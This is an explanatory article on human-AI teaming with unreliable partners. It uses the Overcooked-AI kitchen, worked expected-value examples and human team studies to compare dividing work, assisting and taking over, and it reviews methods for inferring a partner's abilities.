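# Human-AI teaming with unreliable partners: when an AI agent should compensate for a partner's low ability

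## What it means to work with a willing but weak partner

Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, summarise human-AI teaming roughly as an arrangement in which people and AI systems depend on each other to reach a shared goal. This is fairly simple when each side can do its part, but gets harder when one side means well and keeps getting its part wrong.

Suppose a person and an AI agent are playing a game in which they make soup in a small kitchen. The person fills the pot with onions, and the agent collects the cooked soup and serves it. The person walks into a counter, turns the wrong way, puts an onion down beside the pot instead of in it, and goes back for another. After a hundred moves, the pot holds one of the three onions it needs, and the agent is standing next to it with an empty dish. The agent could keep waiting, carry onions to the counter nearest the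 pot so that the person has only a step to cover, or put the dish down and fill the pot itself. The best choice for the team depends on why the pot is still nearly empty and on what the agent can reach.

### Four reasons for an empty pot

When the agent sees a pot with one onion in it, it can't tell from that alone which of four causes is responsible. The person may have low ability, perhaps because the controls are new or the route to the pot is confusing. The person may have the skill but be making little effort. The person may have a different goal, such as earning a bonus unrelated to soup. Or the person may be following a different but workable plan, such as lining up onions on the counter to load the pot in one go, or filling a second pot that the agent has not looked at.

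Strictly, a low-ability partner shares the goal and tries, but often fails at some part of the task. Other causes of the same behavior matter because they call for different responses. In a cooking task, for example, filling the pot may well help the team if the partner can't do it, but if the partner is halfway through a sensible plan, it wastes the agent's time and probably puts the agent in the way.

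People draw this distinction too, at least between ability and effort. *Perspective-Taking and Reactions Toward Poor Performers in Groups* (Halfmann and Thürmer, 2025) reviews ten articles on how people respond to a weak colleague. In one experiment with a physical production task, participants who attributed a coworker's poor output to low ability worked harder than they did alone. Participants whose coworker was able, and so presumably slacking, reduced their own effort to avoid being exploited. But in another experiment, researchers planted a poor performer in teams of four, suggested either low ability or low effort as the cause, and found no difference in how the teams responded. Several of the articles used written scenarios instead of real joint work, so the pattern is suggestive at best. Halfmann and Thürmer also warn that people can misjudge the cause of poor performance.

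A partner can have a different goal without being hostile to the team. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a drop-in soccer match, where a forward may have a contract that pays for goals scored, and a player may dribble when the team usually passes. Such behavior can look like playing against the team even when the player is trying to win.

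Different plans are at least as easy to misread. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) paired people with agents that had practised only with copies of themselves, in a kitchen with two pots. The agents had learned to use only the top pot, while people used both. An agent would therefore wait for the person to deliver a soup from the top pot while the person was busy filling the bottom one. An agent that took this for incompetence would have been wrong, because the problem was its own reliance on one pot.

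Low ability can be all-or-nothing or a matter of degree. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, treat a capability as something a partner either has or lacks. They distinguish capabilities, which concern what a partner can do, from preferences and goals, which concern what the partner wants to do. In their example, a person leaves a household robot to carry a bulky object, which might be a strategy or might mean that the person can't lift it. In their model, an action that needs a missing capability has no effect. Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn (2024), in *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*, give each partner a number on a sliding scale, where zero means random moves and higher values mean play closer to the best available. The person with the onions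 belongs somewhere on this scale. Bringing the onions nearer will probably help a clumsy cook, but it won't help a partner who can't put anything in a pot at all.

### Dividing, assisting and taking over

An agent that divides the work leaves each side to do its own part without help, so it waits with its dish or finds something useful to do within its own job. An agent that assists spends effort on raising the partner's chance of success while the partner still does the part, for example by leaving onions a step from the pot. An agent that takes over does the partner's part itself. Assisting and taking over are both ways of compensating, which means the agent changes its own behaviour to make up for the partner's weakness.

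An agent assists when it helps with its partner's part of the task but the partner finishes it, and takes over when it finishes that part itself. If the agent carries an onion nearly all the way to the pot and the person drops it in, the agent has assisted. Both assisting and taking over use time that the agent might have needed for its own part. Assisting also carries the risk that the partner may still fail, which taking over avoids.

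Management research uses "compensating" more narrowly. *Peer Responses to Low Performers* (2001) lists compensating, training, motivating and rejecting as separate ways colleagues respond to a weak group member. In the wider sense, compensating also includes training a partner, because training fits the definition of assisting, though its benefit comes later.

### Shared rewards and unfamiliar partners

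Researchers usually model the problem as a game with a shared reward, in which both players earn the same amount. Carroll and colleagues use a toy example to show how much the result then depends on the partner's competence. The agent moves left, expecting the person to respond with the move that earns them both 8, but the person makes a mistake and they both get 1, the worst possible result. In a purely competitive game, an opponent's mistake helps the agent. In the companion example, the agent expects 3 but gets 7 when its opponent errs.

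A policy is a rule that fixes a player's action, or the odds of each action, in every situation. The best response to a partner is the policy that earns the most given how that partner behaves. Write $\pi_a$ for the agent's policy, $\pi_p$ for the partner's and $u$ for the team's expected reward. Then $\pi_a^*$ is a best response when

$$u(\pi_a^*, \pi_p) \ge u(\pi_a, \pi_p) \quad \text{for every } \pi_a.$$

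This is Mahlau and colleagues' definition, simplified to two players with one reward. The partner's actual policy, faults included, appears on both sides of the inequality. The agent's best response is probably to stand ready with a dish if its partner is a cook who keeps the pot full, but it may be to fetch onions if the cook can't do that. An agent that maximises the shared reward and knows its partner's real policy will therefore compensate whenever that increases the reward, without needing a special motive or extra rule. However, the agent rarely knows its partner's real policy.

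Self-play, which trains an agent with copies of itself as partners, does not address the problem of a weaker partner, because the copies improve as the agent does. The pair can also settle on arbitrary habits that often fail with a partner from a different training run, as *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) points out.

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of cooperating with a partner the agent has never met, without agreeing on a plan in advance. Mirsky and colleagues list its assumptions: the teammates haven't coordinated beforehand, they share an objective, and the agent can't rewrite the others' policies, though its actions may influence what they do, such as when it moves the onions closer to a cook. The formal challenge that Mirsky and colleagues quote concerns tasks "to which they are all individually capable of contributing as team members". This wording covers a cook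 who bungles the onions but can carry a dish, though not a partner who can do nothing useful.

Zero-shot coordination requires an agent to cooperate well with a new partner from the first episode, with no practice together. Mirsky and colleagues class it as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which every player gets identical rewards. Researchers commonly test for it by training agents separately, pairing them up, and comparing the result with what each agent achieved with its own training partner.

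### The Overcooked-AI kitchen

Many experiments on these questions use Overcooked-AI, an environment that Carroll and colleagues built as a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks move around a small grid of floor and counters. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, let it cook for 20 timesteps, scoop the soup into a dish and carry the dish to the serving area. Each soup served gives both cooks 20 points. At every timestep, each cook picks one of six actions: up, down, left, right, stay put, or interact. The effect of interacting depends on the tile in front of the cook. Carroll and colleagues scored teams on their total points over 400 timesteps, and *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the same length in its experiments. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, but the standard game has no chat channel,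 so the agent can see its partner struggling but can't ask why.

Versions of Overcooked differ slightly. HumanCompatibleAI's public software package, *Overcooked-AI*, allows soups of up to three ingredients and has more than the five layouts from 2019. The experiments in *CooT* (2025) include tomatoes and five kinds of soup. The original five layouts remain the common reference.

| Layout | What it demands | Can one cook make a whole soup? | Self-play score |
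|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Keeping out of each other's way in a tiny room while its one pot stays in use | Yes | 259 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Choosing jobs to suit two separate kitchens with different walking distances | Yes, with more walking | 278 |
| Coordination Ring | Moving round a narrow ring in compatible directions and using both pots | Yes | 214 |
| Forced Coordination | Passing every onion and dish across a counter | No | 199 |
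| Counter Circuit | Handing onions over a long central counter to save carrying them round it | Yes, the long way round | 163 |

The scores are averages that Gessler and colleagues measured for agents playing with their own training partners, so they show roughly what a competent pair earns. At 20 points a soup, 259 points is about thirteen soups. If the episode lasts 400 timesteps, the pair delivers a soup about every thirty timesteps, and the pot is cooking for twenty of those. In Cramped Room, a cook who is slow with the onions delays all the other work.

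Asymmetric Advantages comes closest to an ordinary division of labour. According to *MARS-RA* (2026), the left-hand kitchen has a nearby serving point but keeps its onions far from the pots, and the right-hand kitchen has the reverse. The cooks work most efficiently when the one on the right fills the pots and the one on the left serves, although either can do the whole job alone more slowly.

### Why Forced Coordination rules out taking over

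In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the two cooks, and neither can cross it. One side has the onions and dishes, and the other has the pots and the serving area. The agent can't take over a weak partner's work because it can't reach the items on the partner's side.

This limits how much the team can score. Each soup needs four objects to cross the counter: three onions and a dish. If the weak partner handles $n$ objects in an episode, the team can serve at most $n/4$ soups, however good the agent is. Twelve objects make three soups, or 60 points. The self-play score of 199 corresponds to about ten soups and forty crossings.

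The agent can still divide the work and assist. It can put each object on the counter tile that suits the partner best, and hold the dish back until the pot is full so that the counter doesn't clog. But *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* reports experiments in which a policy learned with one partner could fit that partner's habits about where to leave an onion or a dish, then score lower with a partner whose habits differed. The agent may treat an onion on an unexpected tile as a mistake.

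In the other four kitchens the agent has a real choice, though a weak partner can obstruct it. In a narrow ring, for example, a partner who stands still blocks one of the two ways round. How much a lone cook could score is also uncertain. Carroll and colleagues discarded recordings of human pairs that scored below their rough estimates of what one person could manage alone in about 1,200 timesteps. These cut-offs ranged from 150 in Coordination Ring to 280 in Asymmetric Advantages. The cut-off for Forced Coordination was 160, even though a lone cook can serve nothing there, so the cut-offs are better read as screening thresholds than as measurements of solo play.

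### Which side is the weak one

Hughes and Habli borrow a distinction from the psychology of human teams that fits these kitchens well. Members with divisional roles do different jobs but could each do any of them, while members with functional roles couldn't, typically because one has training that the others lack. Taking over a partner's job is therefore an option only when roles are divisional. Cramped Room has divisional roles. Forced Coordination has roles that are in effect functional, because of the kitchen's layout rather than any difference in expertise. When Hughes and Habli sorted 53 papers on human-AI teaming by features of this kind, they found five distinct types of team, and they question whether findings about one type apply to the others. Results from a single kitchen may likewise not apply to other kitchens.

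The weak partner in a human-AI team can be the AI, and the pair may even consist of two AI systems, one of them unreliable. Gessler and colleagues tested the trained agents in a public demonstration of Overcooked-AI and found that they struggled in Cramped Room, the simplest layout. When a human player left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion, although they could perform every step towards the next soup. Ability evidently depends on the situation as well as on the player. The person then has to decide whether to wait, clear the plates away or cook alone. A person who keeps counting on such an agent is over-relying on it, which means depending on a teammate more than its reliability warrants.

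## When helping, taking over or holding back serves the team best

An agent can decide what to do about a weak partner by estimating how much the team would get done under each choice and picking the highest figure. For a choice $a$ (dividing, assisting or taking over), the team's expected value is

$$V(a) = W_{\text{own}}(a) + W_{\text{partner}}(a) - C(a).$$

Here $W_{\text{own}}$ is the output the team can expect from the agent's own job, $W_{\text{partner}}$ is the output it can expect from the partner's job, whoever does it, and $C$ is what the team loses when the agent gets in the partner's way. Help usually raises $W_{\text{partner}}$, so an agent that considered only that term would help almost every time. The other two terms account for what the team loses when the agent helps.

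### One round with two jobs

This example uses invented figures. Each round has two equally valuable jobs, one for the agent and one for the partner. The agent succeeds at its own job with probability 0.9, or 0.7 if it also helps the partner. If it does both jobs itself, it succeeds at each with probability 0.65. The partner succeeds with probability $p$ alone and $0.5 + 0.5p$ with help, so help halves the partner's chance of failing.

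| Choice | Agent's job | Partner's job | Expected jobs done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide | 0.9 | $p$ | $0.9 + p$ |
| Assist | 0.7 | $0.5 + 0.5p$ | $1.2 + 0.5p$ |
| Take over | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.3 |

Taking over beats assisting when $1.3 > 1.2 + 0.5p$, or $p < 0.2$. Assisting beats dividing the work when $1.2 + 0.5p > 0.9 + p$, or $p < 0.6$. The agent should therefore take over when $p$ is below 0.2, assist when it is between 0.2 and 0.6, and leave the work divided when it is above 0.6. At $p = 0.1$, the team completes 1.0 jobs a round by dividing, 1.25 by assisting and 1.3 by taking over. At $p = 0.8$ the order reverses, with 1.7 jobs from dividing, 1.6 from assisting and 1.3 from taking over.

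Taking over can be the worst option for the team even when the agent is better than the partner at the partner's job. Here the agent is better for any $p$ below 0.65, but at $p = 0.5$, taking over yields 1.3 jobs, against 1.4 for dividing and 1.45 for assisting. The agent does its own job less well when it does both, and the team loses the work the partner would have done.

The figure for taking over also depends on the partner standing aside. A person who hasn't noticed that the agent is filling the pot may keep bringing onions to it, and the two will block each other. If this reduces the team's output by 0.05 of a job per round, the agent should take over only when $p$ is below 0.1. If the reduction is 0.1, taking over is never better than assisting, even with a partner who always fails alone.

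The figures for assisting also need caution, because at $p = 0$ the formula still gives the partner a 50% chance of success with help. That is too high for a partner who lacks a necessary capability altogether. If help achieves nothing, the team gets 0.9 from dividing, 0.7 from assisting and 1.3 from taking over, so assisting is the worst of the three.

The agent has to estimate $p$ from what it sees, and the estimate may be poor. For a single round, though, only the expected value of $p$ matters, because all three expressions are linear in $p$. Suppose the partner is equally likely to be hopeless ($p = 0$) or good ($p = 0.8$). The expected value is 0.4, so the agent should assist, which yields 1.4 jobs. If it knew which partner it had, it would take over from the hopeless one and leave the good one alone, for an average of 1.5 jobs per round, 0.1 more than by assisting.

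### When the dish needs both jobs

So far the task has been additive, meaning that each finished job counts by itself, as when two people each wash their own stack of plates. Soup is different, because a full pot earns nothing until someone serves it. In an all-or-nothing task the team scores only if both jobs succeed, so the agent multiplies the chances instead of adding them. (This assumes that the two jobs succeed or fail independently.) The expected number of dishes per round is then

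- $0.9p$ for dividing,
- $0.7(0.5 + 0.5p) = 0.35 + 0.35p$ for assisting,
- $0.65 \times 0.65 = 0.4225$ for taking over.

Taking over is best below about 0.21, and dividing the work is best above about 0.64. These thresholds barely change between the two kinds of task, so an agent that mistook one kind for the other would still nearly always make the right choice.

A wrong choice loses more output in an all-or-nothing task than in an additive one. With a partner at 0.1, an agent that leaves the work divided gets 1.0 jobs per round instead of 1.3 in the additive task, a loss of 23%. In the all-or-nothing task, it gets 0.09 dishes per round instead of 0.4225, a loss of 79%. The second loss is larger because the partner's failures waste nine-tenths of the agent's good work, all of which would count in the additive task.

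The thresholds are this close partly because of the figures chosen. In an additive task, the agent compares the partner's absolute gain with its own absolute loss. In an all-or-nothing task, it compares the proportional changes. For example, an agent might succeed at its own job 50% of the time, but only 40% while assisting. It should then prefer assisting to dividing the work when $p$ is below 0.8 if the jobs add, but only when $p$ is below about 0.67 if the dish needs both.

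Some tasks need only one success, as when two people search for the same lost key. The team fails only if both searches fail. Dividing yields $0.9 + 0.1p$, assisting $0.85 + 0.15p$ and taking over 0.8775, so the agent should do its own search however weak its partner is. The table compares the three kinds of task using the same figures, with losses given as shares of the best achievable value.

| What the team needs | Take over if $p$ is | Divide if $p$ is | Lost by dividing at $p = 0.1$ | Lost by taking over at $p = 0.9$ |
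|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each job counts separately | below 0.20 | above 0.60 | 23% | 28% |
| Both jobs must succeed | below 0.21 | above 0.64 | 79% | 48% |
| Either job is enough | never | any value | 0% | 11% |

Barnes, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2008), in *Harmful Help*, expected something similar in human teams but did not test it. They suggested that a team that needs every member to succeed would gain from helping its least capable member, while a team that needs only one member to succeed would probably suffer if its most capable member spent time helping.

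Cooking games mix these structures. Each soup is all-or-nothing, but the score adds up over many soups, and an onion stays in the pot once it is added, so a mistake usually delays the dish rather than ruining it. The 79% figure is therefore too harsh for Overcooked-AI, though it may be about right for a task where one bad step ruins the product.

Task structure also affects which partner an agent should help. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, built 324 scenarios in which a language model chooses among actions such as delegating work, checking it, assisting or taking over, and they calculated the lowest-cost choice exactly. In one assembly task, the model can support either of two contributors for the same fee. Supporting the more reliable one gives a lower expected total cost (12.385 against 14.313) because the later work depends more on that contributor, even though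 the less reliable one would improve more with help. Chu and Huang wrote the scenarios and set the costs themselves, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

### Leaving a job to a partner who is worse at everything

Taking over leaves the partner idle, which can be wasteful even if the agent is better than the partner at every job. Economists explain this by comparative advantage, the principle that a job should go to the worker who gives up the least other work to do it, even if another worker would do it better.

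Suppose, again with invented figures, that a kitchen has two pots, so no one ever has to wait for soup to cook. The agent needs 10 timesteps to put an onion in a pot and 15 to serve a soup. The partner needs 40 and 30 for the same tasks. Each soup takes three onions and one serving.

Alone, the agent makes a soup every 45 timesteps. Its partner takes twice as long to serve and four times as long to handle the onions. If the partner handles the onions and the agent serves, a pot fills only every 120 timesteps, so the agent would do much better alone. But if the agent handles the onions and the partner serves, each needs 30 timesteps per soup, so the pair makes a soup every 30 timesteps. Over a 400-timestep episode, that is about thirteen soups, compared with about nine for the agent alone.

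In the time each takes to serve a soup, the agent could put one and a half onions in a pot and the partner only three-quarters of an onion. If the agent took over the whole kitchen after seeing the partner struggle with onions, it would be fixing the wrong problem, because the partner is weak mainly at that job. Before taking over, the agent should consider swapping jobs, so that the partner serves soup while the agent handles the onions and the two still divide the work.

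The swap has to be possible. A wall can prevent it, and a person may not realise that the agent wants to trade. The partner's mistakes must also be fairly harmless. If this partner drops one soup in three on the way to the serving area, the pair is back to one served soup every 45 timesteps, and the agent might as well cook alone.

### Choices that pay off in later rounds

Most teams work together for more than one round, and what the agent does now affects what it can do later. Chu and Huang handle this by adding future costs to present ones. Simplifying their notation slightly, the expected cost of an action $a$ in round $t$, given the history $h$ of what has happened so far, is

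$$Q_t(h, a) = \mathbb{E}[c_t \mid h, a] + \sum_o P(o \mid h, a)\, V_{t+1}(h, a, o).$$

$c_t$ is the cost in this round, including any fee for help and the cost of failure. Each $o$ is something the agent might observe after acting, and $V_{t+1}$ is the lowest expected cost it can achieve from then on. The agent picks the action with the lowest $Q_t$. The last round has no future costs, so the second term disappears and the rule becomes the one-round comparison, with costs in place of benefits.

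The second term can reverse a close decision. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, an agent plans routes with two advisers of uncertain quality. Reserving both advisers' recommended routes has an expected immediate cost of 1.837, slightly below the 1.860 for relying on one adviser. But relying on one adviser lets the agent find out whether that adviser was right, which it can't do if it reserves both and learns only that at least one route worked. Over three rounds, the expected cost is 8.681 if the agent starts with one adviser and 9.282 if it starts by reserving both.

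An agent that is unsure of its partner's ability has some reason to hold back for a while. If it takes over early because it underestimates its partner, it may never see enough of the partner's work to correct its mistake. Learning about the partner matters more when many rounds remain, and doesn't matter in the last one.

### Working harder for a weak teammate

In 1991, Williams and Karau published three experiments on social compensation, in which people work harder in a group because they expect a teammate to do badly. According to the Wikipedia entry *Social compensation*, they hypothesized that this depends on the person expecting others to fall short and caring about the group's product. In the first experiment, they measured how much participants trusted other people, then had them list uses for an everyday object, either for a pooled total or for an individual score. The least trusting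 participants worked harder for the pooled total.

This kind of comparison had a possible flaw. The people working for their own scores sat alongside others doing the same, so they could compare themselves with their neighbours, which might have changed their effort. The journal article *Social Compensation* (2006) reports a direct test of that explanation. The results contradicted it and suggested that the earlier comparisons had, if anything, made the effect look smaller than it is.

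In a pooled list, an extra idea from one person replaces a missing idea from another, so working harder amounts to taking over part of the teammate's share. People who do this when they expect little from a teammate are doing roughly what works best in the one-round example when $p$ is low. But the example holds the agent's effort fixed, whereas people can usually work harder. This may be why it matters whether they care about the result. Doubling the value of every job in the example would double the value of all three options, so the best choice would stay the same. When people also weigh the result against the effort it takes, higher stakes can make extra effort worthwhile.

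### Backing up a teammate who needs it

Psychologists who study teams call helping a teammate with their role "backing up." UC San Diego's *Team Monitoring/Backup Behavior* quotes a 2001 definition by Marks and colleagues that covers coaching a teammate, helping to carry out an action, and completing a task for the teammate. The first two are forms of assisting, and the third is taking over.

Porter and colleagues argued in 2003 that such help depends on legitimate need, meaning that a teammate objectively requires help for reasons beyond his or her control. In their study, teammates helped more when one member had more work than he or she had the resources to handle. Barnes and colleagues add that, in this study and a follow-up, more help was associated with better team performance when one member had a heavy workload. The need in these studies came from overload, not low skill. An overloaded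 person also has a low $p$, so the one-round comparison treats overload and low skill alike if help works equally well for both, which these experiments did not test.

In *When Does Teamwork Translate Into Improved Team Performance?*, Porter, Gogus and Yu (2010) had 69 teams of four students play a radar game on networked computers. Each player guarded one quarter of a no-fly zone against enemy craft, and one player in every team faced far more craft than the others did. In about half the teams, this player had the same equipment as everyone else and could not keep up. In the other teams, the player had all four of the team's tanks, its most powerful equipment, and could manage without help. Porter and colleagues counted how often teammates cleared enemy craft from the busy player's quarter over two 30-minute rounds.

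In the first round, teams with an under-equipped player scored higher the more they helped, while help made no difference to teams whose busy player could cope. The comparison of expected values predicts this, but the difference between the two groups was only marginally significant (p-value < 0.10). In the second round, help made virtually no difference to either group. The change between rounds was significant for teams with an under-equipped player (p-value < 0.05).

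Porter and colleagues think the players had become more skilled by the second round, so help was no longer needed. That also fits the example, in which an agent should stop assisting once its partner passes 0.6. They inferred this improvement rather than measuring it for each player, but average team scores did rise, from about 35,700 to about 39,300 out of a possible 50,000. Teams intervened about 14 times each in the first round and 15 in the second, so on average they kept helping after it had stopped being useful.

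### What the helper leaves undone

Barnes and colleagues used a similar game to study how helping affects the helpers' own work. They divided 272 students into 68 teams of four. In some teams each player had 36 radar targets. In the others one player had 72 and the rest had 24 each, so the team's total was always 144. Players could always clear targets in each other's quarters. The researchers counted the enemy targets that teammates cleared for one designated player, and those they left uncleared in their own quarters.

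After controlling for how the workload was distributed, an increase of one standard deviation in targets neglected by helpers was associated with a drop of 0.51 standard deviations in the team's score. The same increase in targets cleared by the designated player was associated with a gain of 0.34 standard deviations. An agent that left $W_{\text{own}}$ out of its comparison would therefore ignore a factor that mattered a good deal to these teams.

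The evidence that helping caused the neglect is weaker. Barnes and colleagues predicted that teams which helped more would neglect more of their own work, and they count the prediction as confirmed, but the simple correlation they report is negative ($-0.27$). Workload probably explains this, because players with only 24 targets had time both to help and to keep up with their own. More help went with more neglect only in teams with even workloads. In teams with an overloaded player, there was no reliable relation. The researchers assigned the workloads but not the amount of help, so teams that chose to help a lot may have differed from the others in unmeasured ways.

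Even when read cautiously, this result is relevant to the worked example. There, the agent's own success rate drops from 0.9 to 0.7 while it assists, which represents a busy agent. If the agent had time to spare and its success rate stayed at 0.9, assisting would yield $1.4 + 0.5p$. That is better than taking over for every partner, and better than dividing unless the partner never fails. It may therefore be best to help a weak partner only when the agent has time to spare.

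Barnes and colleagues then had the teams play a second half-hour. Players who had received more help in the first half-hour cleared fewer targets in the second, even allowing for their earlier output and new workload (a standardised coefficient of $-0.25$). The effect was concentrated in teams where a teammate could see the player's workload without going to look. A one-round comparison misses this effect, which could change the agent's decision even if it were small. At $p = 0.5$, assisting beats dividing by only 0.05 jobs, so if one round of help lowered $p$ by 0.05, a single later round of divided work would cancel the gain.

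Other studies have found more favorable results for helping. In *Does backing up behavior explain the efficacy-performance relationship in teams?*, 416 students in 104 teams worked on an interdependent computer task. Teams with more confidence in their collective ability performed better, and backing up largely accounted for this link statistically. This is consistent with Barnes and colleagues, since help can benefit the average team and still do more harm than good when everyone is busy.

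The comparison also assumes that everyone cares only about the team's success. A later study by Barnes (2011) compared teams paid only for group results with teams paid partly for individual results. Members with mixed pay worked faster but less accurately, and focused on their own tasks at the expense of backing up their teammates. A person working with an AI agent may have a similar incentive to put their own tasks first, even if the agent was trained on a fully shared reward and has no such incentive.

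Porter and colleagues also asked players how closely teammates had watched one another's work. In teams with an under-equipped player, closer watching was associated with higher scores in both rounds, whereas clearing that player's targets had helped only in the first. They point out that watching takes attention but no equipment, so it should take less away from a player's own job. However, players gave these ratings after each round, and those whose team had just done well may have remembered more watching than there was.

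## How an agent can tell low ability from other causes of failure

To choose between dividing, assisting and taking over, an agent must estimate $p$, the partner's chance of doing their part unaided. It has to infer $p$ from the partner's behaviour, which depends on the partner's goals, beliefs and plans as well as their ability.

### What a skipped job leaves open

If a partner never attempts a job, the agent can't tell from that alone whether she is unable to do it. A person who serves six soups in a row and never touches an onion may be unable to handle onions, prefer serving, or have decided that one job each is quickest. Gordon, Knoblich and Pezzulo (2023) give the example of a shopping trip that people can split up because the vegetables and the cheeses are in different parts of the market. A shopper who takes the vegetables won't buy any cheese, even if she is good at buying it.

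Watching for longer doesn't help if nothing changes. After an observation $o$, the odds between two explanations become

$$\frac{P(\text{unable} \mid o)}{P(\text{unwilling} \mid o)} = \frac{P(o \mid \text{unable})}{P(o \mid \text{unwilling})} \times \frac{P(\text{unable})}{P(\text{unwilling})}.$$

If a seventh soup without onions is equally likely under both explanations, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. The agent learns something only when the explanations predict different behavior. For example, if the agent is stuck at the far end of the kitchen and the pot is empty, a person who merely prefers serving will probably fetch an onion, while a person who can't handle onions won't.

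A failed attempt is usually better evidence about ability than a skipped job, because the person who tried evidently wanted the job done. But people sometimes deliberately impede their own performance to seem more competent, a behavior Xiang, Gershman and Gerstenberg study in *A signaling theory of self-handicapping*. An agent that attributed such a failure to low ability would set $p$ too low.

### Treating every failure as random error

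A simple way to model an imperfect partner is noisy rationality, the assumption that people usually pick good actions, sometimes pick bad ones, and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. If $v(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, the chance that the partner takes it is

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\tau\, v(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\tau\, v(s,a'))}.$$

The inverse temperature $\tau$ sets how reliable the partner is. At $\tau = 0$, the partner is equally likely to pick any action. With two actions whose values differ by 1, it picks the better one 73% of the time at $\tau = 1$ and 95% of the time at $\tau = 3$. Mahlau and colleagues use the same idea to vary their partners' playing strength on a sliding scale.

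A single $\tau$ has to account for every failure, whatever its cause. Suppose a cook must pick up each onion, carry it to the pot and drop it in. She always manages the first two steps but can never do the third, so the agent sees the right result on two steps out of three. If each step is a choice between two actions whose values differ by 1, the best-fitting $\tau$ is about 0.69, and the model then predicts success on two-thirds of attempts at every step. It predicts a 30% chance that she will complete all three steps with any one onion, and a 65% chance that she will get at least one onion into the pot in three tries, when her real chance is zero. It also predicts that she will fumble a third of her pickups, though she never fumbles any. With the thresholds from the one-round example, an agent that set $p$ at 0.30 would assist her when it should take over.

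Fitting a separate $\tau$ to each step would solve the problem in this example, but the agent still couldn't tell a cook who can't drop in onions from one who has some reason not to.

Another approach is to look for the source of the error. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) applies the same choice formula to what a person believes, which may be wrong because the person has forgotten something. For example, someone may search for a phone in places that look irrelevant to an observer but are sensible given the person's faded memory of where the phone was.

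Zhu and colleagues' method tracks many guesses about how fast a person forgets and, for each one, many guesses about what the person currently remembers. After every action, it gives more weight to the guesses that made the action likely. They tested it on simulated users in a small maze, where the user has to look at an object, remember it and later turn into the matching arm. The method recovered the users' rate of forgetting in under 100 steps. Knowing this rate could help an assistant choose between a reminder, which is enough for mild forgetting, and direct advice on what to do next. However, the method was given the maze and the general form of the memory fault in advance, and an agent in someone's kitchen wouldn't have the equivalent information.

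### Estimating capabilities from a finished task

Capability Estimation via Contextual Models (CE-CM), a method from Tisnikar and colleagues at King's College London, represents inability directly. It estimates a capability vector, a list of yes-or-no entries for which actions the partner can carry out. The agent knows the goal and the rewards, but not the vector.

1. The agent completes a task with the partner and records the sequence of states along the way, such as where each object and each player was.
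2. It draws 500 candidate capability vectors at random. In the household experiment, each capability had a 0.8 chance of being present in a draw.
3. For each candidate, a planner works out what both players would have done if the partner had exactly those capabilities.
4. The agent measures how far each planned sequence is from the real one and keeps the candidates that come close enough.
5. It adds these to the candidates kept from earlier tasks and calculates the share that include each capability.
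6. It marks a capability as present if its share is above 0.5, and as missing otherwise.
7. It plans the next task for both players using this vector, carries out only its own half of the plan, and returns to the first step.

Statisticians call this method of sampling and comparing "approximate Bayesian computation." It avoids calculating exactly how probable the observed sequence is under every possible vector, which would take far too long.

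A skipped job can be evidence of low ability here because the planner gives each job to whichever player can do it with less effort. In the household experiment, carrying a plate takes 1 unit of effort for the person and 4 for the robot. If the robot carries the plate, that suggests the person couldn't, because the method assumes that teams don't waste effort. Carrying a blanket takes 1 unit for either player, so the robot carrying it is much weaker evidence.

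In the household experiment, the averaging step leads the agent to assume its partner has any capability that the task doesn't test. When a task never calls for a capability, draws that include it are no more likely to be kept than draws that don't. The capability's share of the kept draws therefore stays near 0.8, and the agent marks it as present.

Averaging also treats the capabilities as independent. Suppose the partner leaves a toothbrush in the study when it belongs in the bathroom, and the only possible explanations are that she can't pick things up in the study, can't put them down in the bathroom, or both. If each capability is drawn as present with probability 0.8, four-ninths of the kept candidates have only the first gap, four-ninths have only the second, and one-ninth have both. Each capability is then present in only 44% of the kept candidates, so the agent marks both as missing,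 which is the least likely of the three combinations. A later task may distinguish the two gaps, for instance if the partner carries a bowl out of the study, which shows she can pick things up there.

### Simulated partners in a house and a kitchen

In the household experiment, a robot and a simulated person tidy a five-room flat. The 20 capabilities are moving to each room and picking up, putting down and washing things in it. One simulated person could move anywhere but handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom. The other could do everything except put things down in the bedroom and living room. Tisnikar and colleagues ran 20 sequences of five tasks.

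After five tasks, the estimated vectors were almost entirely correct for both partners. A robot that always assumed its partner was fully able never corrected its mistakes. A robot that assumed its partner could do only what it had seen her do improved more slowly than CE-CM.

Better estimates also reduced how often the simulated person overruled the robot, which she could do when its intended action clashed with her own plan. At first she overruled about 75% of the robot's actions. After five tasks, the more capable partner overruled fewer than 30% and the less capable one fewer than 5%. The less capable partner probably overruled fewer because her limits left fewer workable plans to choose from. Some of the remaining corrections concerned only the order of actions. The robot's plan and the person's agreed on who should do what at least 75% of the time with the more capable partner and more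 than 95% of the time with the less capable one.

Tisnikar and colleagues then used a version of Overcooked with lettuce, tomatoes, onions, knives and plates, in which players choose commands such as "chop" instead of single steps. The vector has ten entries. One type of simulated partner couldn't handle vegetables, another couldn't chop or deliver, and a third couldn't handle plates or deliver. After five tasks, between 18% and 20% of the entries were wrong.

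The agent gave its partner far fewer impossible jobs than before, even in kitchens and with recipes it hadn't yet seen. But the partner overruled it about as often as before for the first two types, and only modestly less often for the third.

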